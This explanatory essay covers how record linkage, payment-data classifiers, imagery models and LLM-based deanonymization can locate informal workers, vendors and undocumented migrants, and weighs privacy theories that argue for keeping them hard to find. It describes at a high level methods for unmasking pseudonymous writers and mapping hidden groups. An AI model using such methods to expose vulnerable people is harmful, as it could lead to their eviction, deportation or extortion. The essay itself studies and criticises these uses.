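# How AI exposes informal communities that depend on being hard to find

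## What informal communities are and how being hard to find protects them

Informal communities are groups of people who work, trade, lend, farm or live outside official records. They include unlicensed street vendors, cleaners paid in cash, savings groups that no bank supervises, and families without registered title to the land they live on. Part of their safety comes from the effort it takes to find them. AI software that links records, reads payment data, scans satellite images and searches text now makes that effort small.

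An invented but ordinary case illustrates where the records are. A woman sells rice and beans without a trading licence from a roadside stall in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. Her customers pay by phone, she rents a room on a spoken agreement, and every week she puts money into a lending circle, whose members pool their savings and take turns drawing on them.

The mobile money company has the fullest record of her, with the time, amount and both phone numbers for each payment. Her landlord records rents in a notebook, perhaps by first name only. The treasurer of the lending circle keeps a ledger of who has paid in and who owes. A customer has posted a photograph of the stall. They each keep a record for their own purposes and have no reason to ask for the others'.

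To get the whole picture, a tax inspector would have to learn that the records existed, get every holder to hand them over, and work out that a nickname in a ledger, a surname on a phone contract and "back room" in a notebook all refer to the same woman. That would take days and recover only the tax on a few dozen lunches. Even if no law forbids the search, it isn't worth the effort unless a machine can do the matching.

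Payment records like hers are no longer unusual. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*, 79 per cent of the world's adults had an account with a bank, mobile money provider or similar institution in 2025, up from 74 per cent in 2021.

### What counts as informal

Informal activity is work, trade, credit, housing or land use that the state neither registers nor regulates, whether or not it breaks a law. World figures exist only for informal work. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* explains that, under standards labour statisticians adopted in 2023, a job is informal if labour law, taxation and social protection do not effectively cover it, "either in law or in practice". By that measure, nearly 58 per cent of the world's workers have informal jobs, according to the International Labour Organization (ILO),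 the UN's labour agency. The UN Statistics Division puts the share at 57.9 per cent for 2025, barely different from 2015. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports that the ILO expected around 2.1 billion informal workers in 2026.

The share of workers in informal jobs varies widely by region. Lennon puts it at nearly nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa, 51.1 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3.6 per cent in northern, southern and western Europe. People Matters reports that many informal jobs are in registered firms, and that in Cambodia and Timor-Leste more than half of public-sector employment is informal.

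Arguments about informality often run together situations that have little in common:

- Some activity is illegal whoever does it, such as trafficking in drugs or people. The ILO's Recommendation 204 of 2015, which the Australian Department of Employment's *Submission Report on ILO Instrument* reprints, leaves such trades out of the "informal economy" altogether.
- Some activity is lawful in itself but unregistered. Cooking lunch for money is an example, and so is saving with neighbours.
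- Some people do lawful work without having the legal right to live or work in the country. Informality, as the statisticians define it, describes the job and not the worker's papers, so a person without legal status can be on a formal payroll and a citizen can clean houses off the books.

A search for people who are paid in cash will find both citizens and undocumented immigrants, but the consequences differ greatly. A citizen who cleans houses may get a tax bill, while her undocumented colleague may be deported.

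The line between illegal and unregistered work also changes. Many cities treat trading without a licence as an offence. According to the University of Melbourne's *Street vendors' self-help strategies highlight cities' neglect*, this is why vendors stay "off the map" of official plans, although theirs is the most visible informal work. Steiler, in *Processes of Economic Informalization*, a study of vendors and domestic workers in Dar es Salaam, argues that "informal economy" is a contested and value-laden concept, and that politics keeps changing what it covers. In late November 2016, the authorities in the Tanzanian city of Mwanza demolished an unapproved street market. On 6 December, after protests, President John Magufuli went on television and ordered officials to stop forcibly relocating vendors and find them places to trade. The vendors' work had not changed in those weeks. Officials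 could have used a list of their names and pitches, had one existed, either to remove them or to find them places.

### Legibility

Legibility is the degree to which an institution can identify, count, locate and compare people and what they do. The term in this sense comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments gained this ability. Scott had first set out to explain why states always seemed hostile to "people who move around", such as nomads and runaway slaves, and concluded that officials wanted populations they could easily tax, conscript and keep from rebelling. The premodern state was, in his phrase, "partially blind". It knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or harvests, or even who they were.

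In most places, the state pushed people to adopt permanent surnames because tax rolls and conscription lists need a fixed way to tell people apart. Local officials and ordinary people often resisted. Scott thinks they had good reason, since registration could lead to a new tax or a draft.

His most detailed example is a forest. From about 1765 to 1800, mainly in Prussia and Saxony, officials who feared a wood shortage tried to work out exactly how much wood they had. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and they marked every tree with the matching nail. Subtracting the leftover nails from the starting number gave an inventory of the plot. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable timber in a standard tree of each size, and foresters could use their tables to estimate a whole forest's yield with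 only a few checks on the ground.

The tables omitted the fodder, thatch, fruit, kindling and medicinal bark that villagers took from the woods. This did little damage until foresters replanted the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted single species, mainly Norway spruce, in straight rows. Scott calls the result a disaster for the peasants, who lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicines. The new forest was a commercial success for one generation of trees, which could last eighty years, but the second planting faltered. Some villagers still grazed animals and took firewood there because the area was too large to police.

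Officials counted first and then remade what they had counted, and peasants could lose by this even if no official meant them harm. This part of Scott's argument bears most directly on informal communities today. But the argument is drawn from history, and a forest replanted for timber is an extreme case. Governments also count people to help them, for example by vaccinating them.

Legibility also depends on who is looking. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott points out that local names identify people precisely enough for knowledgeable locals, while official names exist to guide a "stranger". Anyone on the Dar es Salaam cook's street can find her. An office across the city would struggle to do so, and would struggle more to find every unlicensed cook at once.

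### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection that comes from information being hard to find or combine, even though it is not secret. The phrase became part of American law through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) kept "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an association that defends journalists' access to information, requested Charles Medico's sheet under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to the public. A state crime commission had described Medico's family company as dominated by organised crime. The requesters wanted only the entries that were already public somewhere.

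They had a good argument. If all of Medico's arrests and convictions were already in public courthouse files, he had almost no privacy left to lose. The appeals court had agreed.

Writing for the Supreme Court, Justice John Paul Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. He argued that if the information had been freely available, nobody would have needed the Freedom of Information Act to get it, and the government would not have had to spend money compiling it. A compilation, he added, has a power over privacy that "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". The FBI also normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned eighty, long after people would have forgotten most of what was in it.

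Obscurity of this kind is different from secrecy because other people may already know the facts. Clerks, police officers and neighbours may all have known about Medico's arrests, if there were any. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a legal scholar's remark that hardly anyone can keep many facts completely secret, so people usually want "selective disclosure". The cook is in the same position, because she has to serve lunch in full view of the street to stay in business.

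Obscurity also differs from anonymity, which means that a record carries no name. The Court recalled an earlier case about disciplinary summaries at the US Air Force Academy, where former classmates might recognise a cadet from other details even with the names removed. Anonymity therefore fails when a reader knows enough about the person from elsewhere. A record that names someone can still be obscure, as in the mobile money company's files, as long as nobody can easily bring the files together.

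The ruling gives informal communities only limited protection. It interprets one exemption in one statute, and the justices noted that whether the Constitution protects such an interest is a separate question. It also restricts only what the government gives to outsiders. The FBI had already built its compilation and continued to exchange it with police forces, and Congress had opened it for certain purposes to banks, licensing officials and the nuclear industry. The opinion discusses a 1970s case in which the Court let New York keep a central computer file of everyone with a prescription for certain drugs. Street vendors usually worry about an agency that has its own database, and the decision gives them little legal defence against that beyond a way to describe the problem.

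### What obscurity holds off and what it hides

Protective obscurity is practical obscurity that shields a group from a specific harm. Deportation is the gravest of these harms for people without legal status, and immigration officers need an address or a workplace to carry it out. Similarly, a city can't clear a settlement it doesn't know about, and an owner can't evict a family without knowing they are there. Tax authorities need some record of past earnings to demand back taxes, and a phone payment log provides one that cash doesn't. Inspectors have to find a stall and its stock before they can confiscate anything.

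Being hard to find only partly protects the cook from extortion. A gang or a crooked policeman on her street can see that she takes money all day. Her absence from the records protects her mainly from extortionists further away, who would need a list to find her.

Being hard to find can also protect people who do harm. An employer who pays in cash and signs nothing can withhold wages, and the worker will have little evidence to show a court. Forced labour can continue in a private house or on a remote farm because no inspector knows that anyone works there. A landlord who keeps tenants off the books may never meet a building inspector, even if the wiring is bad.

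Recommendation 204, as reprinted by the Australian Department of Employment, states that denial of rights at work is most pronounced in the informal economy, and that most people enter it for lack of other work rather than by choice. Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026) reports ILO estimates that 66.5 million domestic workers, more than four in five, were in informal employment in 2025, and that they lack effective protection at more than twice the rate of other employees. These figures do not show how many employers take advantage of the missing protection.

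Being hidden from the state can also leave people under the power of someone closer to them. Scott observed, in a passage quoted in Cato Unbound's *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), that "local elites" kept local society opaque to resist intrusion from above. The economist Brad DeLong used this point against Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), citing Flavius Apion, a great landlord under the Roman emperor Justinian. Apion's hired men beat tenants who displeased him, and the emperor disapproved but could do little about it. DeLong argued that living out of the emperor's sight was hardly a full liberation for these tenants. But Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, so a better register of tenants would have gone to him and might not have protected them.

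Informal workers do not always want to stay unseen. Steiler prints a poem by Anna Mbise in the voice of Dar es Salaam's street traders. The traders in the poem say they pay their taxes, complain that they have no sheds, drains or secure place to sell, and ask for "laws that protect us".

People disagree about what should follow from this. Some see obscurity as close to a right. Others argue that visibility brings informal people the protection they lack. A third group would let communities decide what outsiders may record about them.

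## How software turns scattered traces into a map of a hidden population

A tax inspector looking for the cook in Dar es Salaam would have had to work out that a nickname, a surname and the words "back room" all referred to her. Software can do much of that work, and some programs can identify her trade or neighbourhood without using her name. Such software uses four kinds of material: databases of names and addresses, payment and phone records, pictures, and ordinary writing.

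### Record linkage

Record linkage means using software to decide which entries in different databases refer to the same person or address. When the databases don't share an identity number, the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which often contain misspellings or old information.

The standard method is the Fellegi-Sunter model. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's free linkage program Splink, explains it with two probabilities for each field, such as surname. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person. People marry, move house and make typing errors, so *m* is rarely 1. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. Two strangers have the same sex about half the time but hardly ever the same birth date. Agreement on a field multiplies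 the odds of a match by *m*/*u*. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the field's match weight, so each extra point of weight doubles the odds.

Suppose a tax file and a phone contract show the same surname and the same birth date. Surnames agree in 95 per cent of true matches and 0.1 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 950 and a weight of 9.9. Birth dates agree in 97 per cent of true matches and 0.005 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 19,400 and a weight of 14.2. The calculation also needs a starting point. If the phone company has a million customers and exactly one of them is the right person, the odds before any comparison are about one to a million, which is a weight of −19.9. The total is:

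9.9 + 14.2 − 19.9 = 4.2

Two to the power of 4.2 is about 18, so the odds are about 18 to 1 that the records concern the same person, a probability of roughly 95 per cent.

Counting people gives the same answer. Among a million strangers, about 1,000 share the surname, and on average only 0.05 share both the surname and the birth date. The right customer agrees on both fields about 92 per cent of the time, so the odds that someone who agrees on both is the right customer are 0.92 to 0.05, or about 18 to 1. If the birth dates agreed but the surnames did not, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 against a match.

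Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, which means that agreement on surname must not make agreement on birth date any more likely, either among pairs of records from different people or among true matches. Twins break this rule, and so can migrants whose birth dates nobody knew, because officials often enter 1 January instead. If many of these migrants also come from a region with few surnames, strangers among them will often agree on both fields. Suppose that birth dates agree in 0.5 per cent of false matches within such a group, and that surnames are as rare as before. The odds for the two records above would then be about 5 to 1 against a match, but software using the general figures would still report 18 to 1 in favour.

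How much this matters depends on the data. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, describes tests in which models that allow fields to depend on each other made better matches than the simple model when the fields were poor at telling people apart, and did about as well when the fields were good at it. Sparse or guessed records are closer to the first case.

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, government analysts once waited up to a year for linked data from courts, prisons and probation, but now get it weekly. The program doesn't need labelled examples. It estimates *m* and *u* by guessing which pairs match, calculating the rates, revising the guess and repeating. Officials set a threshold, and the program treats any two records that score above it as belonging to the same person, usually without a human check. The ministry warns that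 linkage may be less accurate for some groups, for instance where their records have more typing errors or gaps.

Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* reports that the program can link a million records in about a minute on a laptop. The ministry's weekly links are for statistics and contain no names. In a separate pilot in Essex, officials use the program to find the police reference numbers of people on probation. They send these numbers to the police each day to learn whether anyone on the list has been arrested. Linked records can also direct immigration enforcement, as they do in ELITE, a tool that shows US officers possible targets on a map.

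### Payment and phone records

A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into categories from examples whose categories are already known. *Harnessing mobile money data to modernise economic measurement in Rwanda* (Aiken, Irafasha and colleagues, 2025) describes using one to look for informal merchants. The central bank gave the researchers a month of the country's mobile money transfers, more than 258 million, with senders and recipients anonymised. Some businesses had bought merchant accounts, but many others took customers' payments through personal ones.

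The team used the registered merchants as examples. For each account, they calculated measures such as the number of payments in and out, the number of different contacts, the days of activity and how much the daily count varied. They trained a model to tell registered merchants from other users, then used it to estimate the probability that each personal account belonged to an informal merchant. Data from traders who registered can therefore help identify traders who did not. An account like the Dar es Salaam cook's would probably score high, with many small payments from different people and a few larger ones to suppliers.

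This works only if informal merchants handle money much as registered ones do, which the team states as an assumption. The "other users" in the training data also include the informal merchants the model is supposed to find, so its score is closer to a measure of how much a user resembles a registered merchant than to a true probability. The researchers planned to check the score against surveys but had not yet done so.

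They want better economic statistics, including a first regular measure of the informal economy. They also list other possible uses, such as comparing the sales VAT-registered merchants report with the payments those merchants receive, so that tax auditors know whom to check. Tax officials in the Indian state of Karnataka have already used payment records to look for unregistered traders.

An earlier project did have survey data. For *Small Businesses and Digital Financial Services*, Buri, van der Westhuizen and Heitmann (2019) worked for the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies. They interviewed 1,275 businesses that traded through personal mobile money accounts in an unnamed African country. A model trained on these examples identified 32,600 likely businesses among one operator's customers, so the operator could offer them suitable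 services. They report 98 per cent accuracy, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the tested accounts belonged to businesses. If the share was 2 per cent, a program that never flagged anyone would also be 98 per cent accurate.

Call records can reveal something about people's wealth even without payment data. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) asked people in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo about their households and, with their consent, matched the answers to their phone records. The records included details such as when people called and how they moved about, but no conversations. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth ranged from 0.20 in a rural Afghan province to 0.59 in Togo. Even the Togo predictions left about two-thirds of the variation in wealth unexplained. A survey of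 about 1,000 people, which is cheap compared with a census, was enough to train a reasonably accurate model.

Such predictions are poor evidence about any one household, but governments have used them. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes how Togo used a model based on phone data to help choose who received emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Satellite and street-level pictures

Image models also begin with labels. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, set out to map poverty across the 13,985 smallest administrative divisions of Sri Lanka. They used the 2012 census to build an index of housing, sanitation and possessions, and labelled the 1,925 divisions below a cut-off as poor.

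They then used a neural network to reduce the satellite images of each division to 128 numbers. They added measurements such as night-time light, vegetation and distance to roads, along with phone records averaged by area. They trained a thousand decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests on these numbers, to learn which combinations went with the "poor" label. The trees' combined output gives each division a score between 0 and 1, and the map colours each division by its score.

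Someone still has to decide how high a score must be to prompt action. Algama and colleagues base that threshold on budget. If a government could afford to help a quarter of the divisions, the highest-scoring quarter would include 83 per cent of those that were poorest on the census index. Ranking by night-time light alone would find 45 per cent. The full model, which combines sources, found 86 per cent of the 25 poorest larger districts, against 69 per cent with satellite measurements alone and 67 per cent with phone records alone.

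The map also misses whatever the label leaves out. The census index measures possessions and identified only 17 of the 25 districts that were poorest by household spending, so a map that copied the index perfectly would still miss the other eight. Choosing a label is harder for informal settlements, since officials and residents may disagree about which streets are informal.

Satellite images show roofs from above, so finding a food stall usually takes pictures from the street. For *Mapping Informality*, a 2025 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Co used a search program to collect street-level images from two districts of Ho Chi Minh City that seemed to show informal uses of the pavement. Co checked the images by hand, then trained a small image model on them to distinguish, for example, fixed vendors from mobile ones.

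Precision is the share of such a model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. Co's model scored between 0.62 and 0.78 on both, so roughly two to four flags in ten were wrong. A general-purpose model with no special training missed fewer vendors but had trouble telling mobile stalls from fixed ones. Co hopes planners will use the results to recognise the value of street trade and deal with real hazards, but the same images would also help an inspector who wanted to clear vendors off the pavement.

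### Free text

Language models can also search text that isn't organized into columns or categories, such as forum posts, reviews and chat messages. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could identify people from their pseudonymous writing. In outline, a model condenses someone's writing into a profile, looks for people who fit it, compares the best candidates and gives no answer if none is convincing.

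The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the team already knew who they were. They removed the names and links, then had a language model search the web to identify the users. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the identifications it made were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

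In a separate test, the team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When 99 per cent of the matches had to be correct, an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent of the accounts, while language models found 45.1 per cent.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the models change the cost of identifying people more than the ability to do it. The models use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but few people were ever worth an investigator's time. The researchers conclude that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users "no longer holds".

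They also warn that their test profiles were easier to match than most, since people who openly link two accounts have little reason to be careful in either. In one of their harder tests, matching Reddit users across film forums by the films they discussed, recall was only 2.8 per cent at 99 per cent precision. People who wrote more were much easier to match. At 90 per cent precision, the method found 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

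Programmers with public careers also don't represent street vendors well. A cook with no professional profile online has nothing for a program to match her posts to. But a post can reveal a place or a trade even if the writer stays anonymous. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 inferred that a Reddit user lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre common there.

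People are bad at noticing such clues in advance. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded in 28 per cent of cases. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Making the text vaguer worked better, but a food vendor who is vague about where she'll be will lose customers.

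### Wrong about homes, right about districts

All four techniques make mistakes, but a tool that is often wrong about people can still do a lot of harm to a community, as the worked example below shows.

Suppose a city uses a classifier to find homes with an unlicensed kitchen, which make up 2 per cent of its homes. The classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other homes. Two of the city's districts have 1,000 homes each, and the share with an unlicensed kitchen is 20 per cent in the first district and only 1 per cent in the second.

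| Area | Homes | Target homes | Correct flags | Wrong flags | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 | 73% |
| First district | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 40 | 220 | 18% |
| Second district | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | about 49 | about 58 | 85% |

About 73 per cent of the flags across the city are wrong, so an inspector who visited a flagged home at random would usually find an ordinary kitchen. This happens even though the classifier isn't especially bad, and statisticians call it the base-rate problem. Target homes are so rare that the 5 per cent of other homes wrongly flagged outnumber the 90 per cent of target homes correctly flagged.

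The districts are still easy to tell apart. Their counts differ by about 160, while chance would typically move either count by only seven or eight if the errors are independent from home to home. Anyone who knows the two error rates can also work out the real share of target homes. In the first district, 22 per cent of homes have a flag. Subtracting the 5 per cent that would be flagged if there were no targets leaves 17 per cent. Dividing that by 0.85, the difference between the flag rates for target homes and other homes, gives 20 per cent.

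A much worse classifier would also show a difference between the two districts. If it caught only 60 per cent of target homes and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the others, it would flag about 280 homes in the first district and 204 in the second. Errors about single homes largely cancel out across a thousand homes.

The errors cancel only if the classifier makes them at about the same rate everywhere. Suppose the second district is full of student houses, where late-night cooking and frequent small payments look like a business, and the original classifier wrongly flags 20 per cent of homes there. It would flag about 207 homes, nearly as many as in the district with all the kitchens. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found errors about 11 per cent larger in divisions that differed sharply from their neighbours. A small informal settlement surrounded by wealthy streets may therefore be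 harder to detect than the example suggests, and a map could put it in the wrong place.

Researchers have located undeclared work in this way without naming anyone. In *Refugees in Undeclared Employment*, Bruckschen, Koebe and colleagues (2019) studied Syrian refugees in Turkey, only 1.3 per cent of whom had received a work permit by 2017. The data contained no individual records, only total calls and messages for each phone mast, with refugees' traffic counted separately. Because so few refugees could work legally, the researchers treated signs of work as signs of undeclared work.

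At the start of the hazelnut harvest, refugees' calls in Ordu province rose by 241 per cent, compared with 163 per cent in the rest of the country. After comparing masts in Ordu with similar ones elsewhere, the team estimated that the harvest had raised weekly calls by about 85 per cent. The team also studied the construction site of Istanbul's new airport, where refugees used their phones heavily by day and little at night. The comparison with other masts was much less convincing there and gave an estimated effect of about 9 per cent.

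The team's entry to a data competition, *Refugees in undeclared employment*, adds a search for other places with the same daily rhythm as the airport. The search found 60, including an industrial park where refugees probably did work. Many others were false alarms, such as shopping centres, hospitals and Istanbul's Grand Bazaar, where the team could not tell workers from visitors in the data. The researchers could spot these by looking at an online map, and a labour inspector could do the same. They hoped to help fight dangerous and underpaid work, and the published chapter proposes using the method to make "controls" more effective, though a control might lead to a refugee either recovering her wages or losing her job.

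A conclusion like this, about where a group is or what it does, is a group-level inference. It can harm the group's members without naming any of them. Deleting names from the data does not prevent this harm. Showing that most flags are wrong does not prevent it either, although that error rate is a strong reason not to fine or evict a household based on a flag. Officials who want to clear a settlement or raid a harvest need to know where and when to go, and can find out who is there when they arrive.

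Their targets' neighbours may suffer too, since 800 of the 1,000 homes in the first district have no unlicensed kitchen. If a health agency used the same map to decide where to send nurses, the wrong flags would lead only to some wasted visits. Whether a map is acceptable therefore depends on its error rate, on whether someone will act on homes or on whole districts, and on what they will do there.

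### The price of looking

Before software did the work, cost was often the main limit on searches like these. The argument became prominent in American law through *United States v. Jones* (2012), a Supreme Court case about a satellite tracking device that police had fixed to a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so police did it only in unusually important cases.

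Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, measured those practical protections by comparing the costs of different ways to track a suspect. Following a suspect secretly with five cars cost about $275 an hour, or $184,800 over 28 days. A satellite tracker cost $0.36 an hour, or $240 over the same period, because agents were needed only to install and remove it. An older radio beeper, which two agents had to follow by car, still cost more than $100 an hour.

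Bankston and Soltani propose a rule for courts: if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, it has removed a protection that people relied on, and the law should replace that protection. The rule would apply to the satellite tracker but not to the beeper. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. To the objection that such a rule punishes the police for being efficient, they reply that better policing is welcome, but a sudden large increase in police power needs new legal limits.

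Their rule was designed for location tracking and concerns the US Constitution's limits on government searches, so it would not restrain a landlord or a criminal gang. Their calculations also leave out the cost of reviewing the data, which in 2014 could take an investigator a lot of time. Language models have now made much of that work cheap. At $4 a person, the price of following one car for four weeks would pay for about 46,000 attempts at the identification task set by Lermen and colleagues. The tasks are different, but the comparison gives an idea of how many people someone can now afford to look for.

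Getting the records can still be hard. The researchers in Rwanda needed the central bank's cooperation, and a tax inspector in Dar es Salaam would need a legal power, a contract or a leak to obtain the mobile money company's files. Acting on a map also costs money, since a city must pay for police and bulldozers to clear a settlement. For people whom matching software can already pick out, much of the remaining protection depends on who holds the records and what they will agree to share.

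## The case for leaving informal communities hard to find

The mobile money company, the landlord and the lending circle's treasurer each have records of part of the Dar es Salaam cook's life. Some scholars argue that such records should stay separate, though few of them were writing about food stalls. Their arguments come from American privacy law, the philosophy of information and research on city politics in Latin America, and some withstand objections much better than others.

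### Obscurity as a condition of ordinary life

Most people know very little about most of the people they see. *The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) cites the evolutionary biologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can recognise about 2,000 others but truly know only about 150. People therefore expect that most onlookers in public won't know who they are or what they are talking about, and they expect the same online. Hartzog and Stutzman think courts are wrong to treat anything a stranger could conceivably find as public.

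"The Case for Online Obscurity" defines online information as obscure if it lacks at least one of four things: search visibility (a search engine can find it), unprotected access (no password or privacy setting blocks it), identification (it shows whom it concerns) and clarity (an outsider can understand it). Suppose a member of a lending circle photographs a page of its ledger and posts the picture in the circle's private chat. The picture lacks all four. No search engine indexes the chat, only members can open it, the page gives nicknames, and a stranger wouldn't understand an entry such as "2 hands, Sat". But if someone forwards the picture to a tax office, the office may find the surnames by linking the page to other records and use a language model to work out the abbreviations.

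*Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2015) stresses that such protection is only probabilistic, because the effort deters most searchers but a determined enemy can still succeed. The paper argues that debates about government surveillance are mostly about keeping it "hard but possible", for instance by requiring a warrant. It also cites a 2008 ruling by a New York court that a county executive had gone too far by posting an online "Wall of Shame" with the names and photographs of people arrested for drunk driving. The arrests were already public record, but the court objected to how widely and permanently the website publicized them.

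In *The Mythical Right to Obscurity*, Anderson argues that privacy scholars overstate the harm of exposure and understate its benefits. Her main example is a bystander's 2010 video of a Seattle policeman punching a teenage girl during a stop for jaywalking. Thirty years earlier, few people would have heard about the punch, but the video started a national argument, and the city reviewed its arrest tactics. Anderson also notes that many people recover from embarrassing exposure. One young lawyer's profane email about his firm travelled around the world, and the firm still hired him full-time. She adds that people can reduce the harm by posting a reply.

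These examples of recovery have little to do with informal communities. A vendor who has lost her stock to inspectors, or a family facing deportation, has suffered worse than embarrassment, and replying doesn't help when the information is true. Anderson's example of the policeman is harder to answer. A theory about the cost of finding information applies equally to the officer, the girl he punched, and an employer who pays in cash and withholds wages. Hartzog and Selinger themselves call obscurity a "fundamentally descriptive" concept.

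The "hard but possible" standard does allow some wrongdoers to be exposed. An inspector who has received a worker's complaint has enough reason to visit the house where she works, even if the visit takes a lot of effort. But a live-in maid whose employer has taken her phone can't complain, and perhaps only a broad search would find her.

Obscurity also protects people unevenly. A trader who takes only cash is harder to find than one whose customers insist on paying by phone. Obscurity can also disappear suddenly. Hartzog and Stutzman ask, for example, what happens if a website adds facial recognition to photographs that people uploaded years earlier. One of their remedies is a "duty to maintain obscurity", under which people may pass information on only if they keep it about as hard to find as it was when they received it. Such a duty could bind the members of a lending circle who agreed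 to it, but not a tax office that obtained the circle's ledger some other way.

Obscurity theory therefore explains well what informal communities lose when searching becomes easy, and it gives a reason to be wary of searching everyone. Deciding whom to protect, and from whom, requires a further argument.

### Harm that reaches a whole group

Researchers located the Syrian hazelnut pickers in Turkey from call totals alone, so hiding names would not have protected the pickers. In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) consider this typical. They write that most data analysis looks for "types, not tokens", meaning kinds of people rather than particular people, and they ask whether privacy might belong to a group as well as to each of its members.

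Analysts may not realise which group they have found. In a chapter of the same book, Kammourieh, Baar and colleagues warn that a group can suffer discrimination without its members or even the analysts knowing. For example, a lender might mark down districts where people top up their phones in small, irregular amounts, and never learn that most of the residents are migrants.

Aid organisations use the term "demographically identifiable information" for data that can place people in a group, such as an ethnic minority or the residents of a camp, even if it identifies none of them individually. UNICEF (2020) includes it in its work on group data. Raymond (2017) discusses charities and human rights organisations, which collect a lot of this data with good intentions, in *Beyond "Do No Harm" and Individual Consent*. Asking for consent from each person whose data is collected does little to protect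 neighbours whom the results also describe but who were never asked.

Data protection law has the same gap. Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of Alice, who agrees to share health data from a wearable device. The data helps a model find a raised cancer risk in her postcode, and her neighbour Bob may then face tougher insurance checks. Bob gave nobody any data, so he receives no notice and has no practical way to object. Colorado requires companies to delete certain sensitive inferences within hours unless the person consents, but a company can't ask for consent from someone it can't identify. Dickey writes that no existing law gives a neighbourhood its own privacy right.

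Some philosophers would create a right to group privacy. *Big Data and Large Numbers of People* compares group privacy to national self-determination, which belongs to a nation as a whole rather than to each citizen.

One problem with the comparison is that it's unclear who would exercise the right. Nations have governments to do so, but the people whom a classifier flags as running unlicensed kitchens may never have met. An established community has people who can speak for it, but they may be its landlords or labour contractors. A farm owner, for example, could invoke the hazelnut pickers' privacy to keep out an inspector looking for unpaid wages. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors to their book disagree about what kind of group they mean.

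A defender of group privacy could propose protecting groups by placing a duty on whoever uses the data, instead of giving the group a right. Before acting on a map of informal kitchens, for instance, a city would have to show how the action would affect the district's residents, and nobody would need to speak for the group. In that form the argument still holds, because people can lose their homes or jobs through an inference that gives none of them any legal standing.

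### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges whether exposure is acceptable by the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Patients expect a doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist but not with their employer. Under this theory, passing on information violates privacy when it breaks such a norm, even if the information was not secret.

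A description of an information flow names the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes (Nissenbaum's "transmission principle"). Suppose a mother without legal status shows a school her rent receipt to prove that her child lives in the district, and the school's records contractor later sells the address to an immigration agency.

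| Part of the flow | Receipt goes to the school | Address goes to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mother and child | Mother and child |
| Sender | Mother | Records contractor |
| Recipient | School office | Immigration agency |
| Kind of information | Name, address, rent paid | Name and address |
| Terms | She shows it to enrol her child | The agency buys it without telling her |

The landlord and the school already knew the address, so it was not secret. Sharing it was still a violation because the sender, the recipient and the terms of sharing were new.

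Nissenbaum allows that a new flow of information can break a norm and still be justified, if it serves people and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. The sale to the immigration agency fails this test, because schools exist to teach children and parents who hear about the sale may stop enrolling theirs. But suppose the landlord has put twelve people in a basement with bad wiring, and the receipt reaches a fire inspector who can order repairs and does not report tenants. The mother didn't expect that either, but it makes her home safer. Contextual integrity can therefore allow a search for dangerous landlords and rule out a search for their tenants. Obscurity theory alone gives no basis for this distinction.

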